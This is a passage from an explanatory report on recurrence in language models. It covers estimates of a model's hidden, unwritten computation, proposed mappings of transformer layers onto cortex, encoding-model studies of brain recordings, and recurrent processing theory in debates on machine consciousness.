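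The author designed the test so that a model with a shared cache could, in theory, do the calculations in sequence without writing them down. But all the steps are in the prompt, where the long chain through a shared cache usually does not form. Such a chain could explain Astra's result only if OpenAI processes prompts in an unusual way, for example token by token.

A more general problem is that a looped model and a one-way stack can give identical answers to every question on a test, as the two versions of the WORK network can.

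Nor does a threefold increase in length require a large increase in depth. By the formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their shuffling experiments, tripling the sequence length takes

$$4.8 \times \log_2 3 \approx 7.6$$

more layers. They used small transformers trained on a single task, so the figure does not carry over directly to Astra. It does suggest that a limit of twice GPT-4's depth still leaves room for much longer hidden calculations. Geoffrey Irving, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, reports a similar view among experts on circuit complexity, who told him that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low.

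Astra might also simply make fewer mistakes. If each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a model solves half of the problems at the length $n$ for which

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of making no error falls to 50% after about 69 steps. With a third of that rate, it takes about 208 steps. Better training could lower the error rate this much without changing the architecture. Pachocki writes that improved pretraining makes models much smarter even when they do not reason in writing, although he does not discuss this test.

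#### A broader set of tasks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) measured the same kind of ability with a wider range of tasks, from puzzles to programming. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model solves half the time. Without written reasoning, Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. On a task that requires following a chain of up to ten references, accuracy rose from 63% to 100%.

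Astra's time horizon is uncertain because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. A direct fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers considered this uninformative, so they added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks that take people 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail every task. That lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. GPT-5.5's estimate is also imprecise, ranging from 50 seconds to about an hour.

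Ordinary layers might be enough to explain even this improvement. Earlier experiments with open models, which had several confounding factors, suggested that the time horizon doubles when a model has 1.3 times as many layers. By that rule, doubling the number of layers multiplies the time horizon by

$$2^{\log 2 / \log 1.3} \approx 6.2$$

which would raise GPT-5.5's 3 minutes to about 19. The calculation assumes that Astra is twice as deep as GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has not published the depth of either model.

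The researchers also added meaningless counting tokens after the questions. Adding 500 of them raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. If Astra could pass states from deep layers back to early layers at later tokens, each extra token could lengthen its hidden chain of computation. But an ordinary transformer can also use extra positions to do more computation in parallel, so either design could produce the gain.

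## Comparing language models with the brain

Researchers compare transformers with the brain by matching parts of the architecture to parts of the cortex, and these comparisons show a clear difference in feedback. They also test how well a model's internal states predict recorded brain activity, but the similarities they find could arise with or without feedback.

### A transformer layer as a patch of cortex

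König and Negrello (2026), in *The neuroscience of transformers*, propose that a small patch of cortex works somewhat like one layer of a transformer. They call the patch a hypercolumn. In the visual cortex, its neurons all process the same small region of the visual field. This is how they match the parts:

| Transformer | Proposed counterpart in the cortex |
| --- | --- |
| The state at one position | The activity of all neurons in one hypercolumn at one moment |
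| A transformer layer | The circuit inside that hypercolumn, from cortical layer 4 to layers 2/3 and then layer 5 |
| Values | Signals from cortical layer 4 to layers 2/3 |
| Keys | Sideways signals from neighbouring hypercolumns |
| Queries | Long-range feedback from higher areas, which arrives in cortical layer 1 |
| Softmax | Competition between signals through inhibitory neurons |
| Attention heads | Groups of neurons in one hypercolumn that share an input but receive different context |

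König and Negrello offer this as a hypothesis and do not claim that neurons carry out the transformer's equations.

The queries are where the two systems differ most. A transformer computes the query for a token from the state that the layer below produced at the same position. In the proposed cortical version, the query at processing stage $m$ and time $t$ also depends on a signal $r$ from higher areas. Leaving out normalisation, the two are

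$$q_i^{\ell} = W_Q\,h_i^{\ell-1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_t^{(m)} = \Phi\big(X_t^{(m)},\ r_t^{(m)}\big)$$

where $X$ is the current activity at that stage and $\Phi$ is some function of the two inputs. König and Negrello therefore list the absence of top-down signals during a pass among the transformer's departures from the cortex. In their scheme, feedback does more than make neurons in a lower area fire more or less. It changes which of the lower area's inputs combine with one another.

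Looped transformers come closer to the brain's feedback between levels than standard transformers do. Mu and Wang found that in Ouro, a looped transformer, queries in later loops carry an intermediate result from earlier ones.

Language models and the brain also differ in how much of their input comes from outside. In an ordinary transformer, the embedding strongly influences the state. In the brain, the thalamus, which relays input from the eyes, supplies only about 10–15% of the synapses on the cortical neurons it connects to, and most of the rest come from within the cortex.

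### What experiments could test

No single experiment could refute the choice to describe a hypercolumn's activity as a token, but the proposed roles of the pathways are easier to test. If feedback supplies the queries, disrupting it should have a larger effect on which hypercolumns influence one another than on how strongly their neurons fire. A change of context should also affect cortical layers 2/3 and 5 more than layer 4. Both results would also fit other theories in which feedback adjusts processing, so they would be weak evidence for this mapping.

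If the cortex follows the same order of steps as attention in a transformer, signs of a match between feedback and sideways signals should appear first, then inhibition, then a change in how well layer 4 signals get through.

König and Negrello also suggest using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the rule changes. The cards look the same before and after the change, so the task separates the rule from what the person sees. In the proposed mapping, the query represents the current rule, the keys represent the features of the cards, and the values carry the choice. Disrupting feedback should make it harder to adopt a new rule, while disrupting sideways connections should make it harder to match the cards even for someone who knows the rule.

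So far the proposal is a verbal mapping, and nobody can run this test properly until a working model shows that these roles are distinct. A rival proposal by Granier and Senn, which König and Negrello discuss, assigns attention heads to whole cortical areas instead of groups of neurons in one hypercolumn. Researchers have so much freedom to choose the counterparts that being able to draw up a mapping is little evidence for it.

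Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, see four parallels between the algorithms of transformers and the cortex: both combine information over time, use a fairly uniform circuit for many tasks, learn from prediction errors and have a form of attention. They note that the circuits differ, because the cortex is recurrent and receives its input bit by bit, while a transformer is one-way and can take in a whole text at once. They suspect that this difference is not fundamental, because recurrent versions of the transformer perform comparably. However, the performance of those versions does not show that an ordinary transformer has feedback.

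Their most testable idea is that attention in the cortex may select relevant signals at every level of processing, as a transformer does at every layer. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the brain selects these signals at an early or a late stage. If it selects at every level, the apparent site of selection could vary with the task, which would explain the conflicting results.

### How an encoding model works

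Most direct comparisons with brain recordings use an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from a language model's internal states. Researchers

1. record brain activity while people listen to a story
2. give the language model a transcript and save its state at each word, for one layer
3. fit a linear formula that predicts the activity at one place in the brain from these states, using most of the story
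4. predict the activity for the remaining part
5. calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded activity.

If $x_t$ is the model's state at time $t$ and $y_t$ the recorded activity, a common version of the third step chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_t (y_t - w \cdot x_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term keeps the weights small so that the formula does not overfit the recording. The correlation in the last step, often called the brain score, is a fair test because the formula was fitted without that part of the story.

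The method resembles probing, except that the formula predicts brain activity instead of a property of the text. Like probing, it cannot show how a system computed the information it detects.

### Layers in the model and moments in the brain

*Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2025) used recordings precise enough to follow the processing of single words. Nine patients with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on the surface of the brain for medical reasons, listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The main analysis used GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 48 layers. The researchers fitted 7,728 formulas per electrode, one for each layer at each of 161 moments from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after.

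For each layer $\ell$, they then looked for the time $\tau$ at which its states predicted the activity best:

$$\tau^*(\ell) = \arg\max_{\tau}\ r(\ell, \tau)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between prediction and recording. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a language region that includes Broca's area, early layers matched activity near the start of the word and later layers matched later activity. These are the results for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly:

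| Area, from lower to higher in the language pathway | Electrodes | Correlation between layer and best time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | No clear pattern |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 |

The spread in timing across layers was largest in the temporal pole, where the first layer best matched brain activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. A match before the word could mean that the brain was predicting it, or that the model's state still contained information about earlier words.

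The same order could arise without similarity in processing. If early layers represented the previous word, late layers the current one and middle layers a blend, the best time would also shift from layer to layer. Goldstein and colleagues built 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by blending the first and last, and the real layers followed the order in time more closely than the artificial ones did. They also found the order with Llama 2, a newer model. But neighbouring layers share most of their contents through the residual stream, so the 48 points behind each correlation are far from independent, and the result for the temporal pole depends on only six electrodes. The effect also appeared in a separate statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and patients.

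Goldstein and colleagues suggest that a language area may do over time what the model does across layers, which would make a recurrent network a better match for the cortex than a stack of layers. But they did not test a recurrent model, and they note that signals travelling between areas could produce the same sequence within one area. Even a loop inside the inferior frontal gyrus might only connect neurons at the same level. The order in time is therefore good evidence that the brain processes a word in stages, but it does not show that a higher level influences a lower one.

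Matching layers to places in the brain has worked less well. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, analysed brain scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. They divided the brain into 416 regions and predicted the activity in each from the 12 layers of a multilingual BERT. If the model's depth mirrored the brain's hierarchy, later layers should have predicted higher areas better. But most pairs of layers had scores that did not differ significantly in most regions, even though layers further apart had less similar states. GPT-2 gave a similar result. The layers differed more in Mistral, a larger model, but still without a simple progression from lower to higher areas.

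These results are compatible with the timing results, because the scanner took one image every two seconds, which is too slow to detect a sequence that lasts half a second. However, the scanner results count against the idea that each successive layer of the model corresponds to a higher level of the cortical hierarchy.

### Attention heads and distant context

A late layer's state contains most of what earlier layers added, which may be one reason different layers predict brain activity about equally well. In *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* (2024), Kumar, Sumers and colleagues therefore looked at what each attention head adds. They used the outputs of BERT's 144 heads to predict the brain activity of 63 people listening to stories. Together, these outputs predicted the activity about as well as the full states did, and better than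 standard grammatical labels in most language areas.

Kumar and colleagues then compared how much each head contributed to the predictions for different parts of the language network. Two patterns accounted for 92% of the differences. One of them correlated at 0.65 with how far back in the text a head usually draws information from. Heads that draw from further back were more important for prefrontal areas and the front of the left temporal lobe, which earlier research had linked to longer stretches of a story. The grouping of information into heads matters, because when they shuffled the formula's weights among the heads in each layer, the first two patterns accounted for only 17% of the differences.

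Transformers and the brain both seem to treat nearby context differently from distant context, but they may not do so in the same way. A transformer can attend directly to a word from several sentences ago, while König and Negrello point out that the cortex has loops that can maintain and revise its activity over time. Kumar and colleagues warn that a model can predict brain activity better than other models and still be a poor account of how the brain works.

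### Why good prediction does not show shared wiring

A brain and a language model that receive the same story both respond to properties of the story. Suppose rare words cause more activity in some brain area, and the model's states also indicate how rare a word is. A formula can then predict this activity from the model's states, even if the brain and the model have nothing else in common.

There is evidence that such shared properties explain much of the match. Yang and colleagues found that BERT's states did not consistently predict brain activity better than fixed word vectors, which are the same in every sentence. However, they gave BERT only the current sentence as context, about 15 words on average. Kumar and colleagues gave it more context and found an advantage in several brain areas. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that earlier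 work found some similarity to brain data even in untrained models, and more after training. Architecture alone cannot explain that increase, because training changes only a model's weights.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to find sentences that should excite or suppress the brain's language network. The sentences had the predicted effect in new participants. The response depended most on how surprising and how well formed the sentences were, and a system could track both properties with or without feedback.

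The loop and the three-layer stack for the smudged letter in WORK illustrate the problem. Their values match at every step, so if one network's values predicted a neuron's activity, the other's would predict it equally well.

Comparing recurrent and one-way models on the same recordings helps only if the models are otherwise alike. Ohmae and Ohmae report that the signals in GPT, a one-way model, resemble those of the cortex more closely than the signals in BERT or in Google's recurrent translation system from 2016. But the translation system learned from sentences that people had translated, while GPT learned to predict the next word, so the result is weak evidence about recurrence. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) argues that recurrent models remain important for this research and are more than a stage on the way to transformers.

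Adding layers to a model can also improve its match to brain activity in similar ways to adding loops, as Kar and colleagues found for vision in monkeys. A fairer comparison for language would be to train a looped transformer and an ordinary one on the same text and task, with similar computation, and test which better predicts how brain activity changes after a word. A better score for the looped model would still be only indirect evidence of recurrence in the brain. A more direct test is to disrupt feedback in the brain and record from the lower area, as researchers have done in mice.

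### Recurrent processing and machine consciousness

Feedback also matters in the debate about whether AI systems could be conscious. Neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory holds that the first forward sweep through the brain is unconscious and that conscious perception requires recurrent processing. If this is also true of machines, a purely one-way network cannot be conscious, however capable it is.

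Chalmers (2023), in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, discusses the lack of recurrence as one of several objections to consciousness in language models. Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how far a system forms a whole that cannot be reduced to its parts, leads to the same objection because it assigns a value of zero to one-way systems. One of his replies is that recurrent language models exist and were the usual kind a few years earlier. On this view, the objection applies to one design and leaves open whether a language model of another design could be conscious. Chalmers turns the objection into a challenge to build models with genuine recurrence and memory. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), he put the probability that the models of the time were conscious below 10% and gave considerably higher odds for extended successors.

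In 2023, Butlin and colleagues compared AI systems with a list of indicators of consciousness they had drawn from recurrent processing theory and several other theories. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports their conclusion that no current system was a strong candidate for consciousness, though they saw no obvious technical barrier to building systems with many of the indicators. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) points out that both this assessment and one from 2025 depend on computational functionalism, the view that what a system computes determines whether it is conscious, whatever hardware it runs on.

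#### Recurrence through written text

One could reply that ordinary language models already have recurrence when they write, because each token they produce returns to the first layer. König and Negrello, who are not discussing consciousness, call this an "algorithmic recurrence", although each forward pass remains one-way. The loop can run thousands of times over a long answer.

Chandaria and colleagues consider token-by-token generation "a very shallow form of iteration". They argue that several levels of the brain's hierarchy constrain one another at the same time, whereas a language model finishes one pass before starting the next, and only the text connects them. This may understate the connection, since later passes also read the key-value cache, but the cache doesn't give shallow layers access to deep states. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also finds no genuine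 recurrence within a single pass.

Another difference from the brain is that a written token starts a new column of states and leaves the old ones unchanged, whereas feedback to V1 changes the activity of neurons that are still responding to the same picture. If the token channel is the only source of recurrence, then, oddly, a model has recurrence while it writes a sentence but not while it reads the same sentence in a prompt. Someone who relies on the token channel would have to accept that the theory has different implications in the two cases, or find recurrence elsewhere in the model.

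Prompting a model to reflect on itself does not add the missing feedback between levels of representation. Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, distinguish the recursive behaviour that such prompts induce from recurrent connections in the network. The reports of inner experience that models give in response are therefore not evidence about their architecture.

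#### Algorithms or physical causes

Chandaria and colleagues caution that how a model functions cannot be fully inferred from its one-way structure. They cite an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the phrase "not feeling angry" activated a representation of anger in early layers. Later layers suppressed it as the model took the "not" into account. The model replaced an early interpretation with a better one without any backward connection. This resembles what feedback does in perception, but "not" comes before "angry", so attention to an earlier word could explain the correction.

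Whether such a process could satisfy recurrent processing theory depends on what the theory means by recurrence. Chandaria and colleagues distinguish two readings. On one, the theory is about algorithms, so a one-way network that carries out the same algorithm as a loop should also count as recurrent. The WORK loop and the WORK stack would then be classified the same way, and whether a language model counts as recurrent would depend on what its layers have learned to do.

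If the theory is about physical causes, the parts of the system must influence one another. The WORK stack would fail this test. On the first reading, looping is a stronger reply than the token channel because it returns a full internal state to earlier layers. On the second, it may not help much, because the criterion that Chandaria and colleagues propose requires the parts to influence each other simultaneously, not just in sequence, and a looped transformer runs its layers one after another. The hardware would also matter, since the same program can run on chips with different physical structures.
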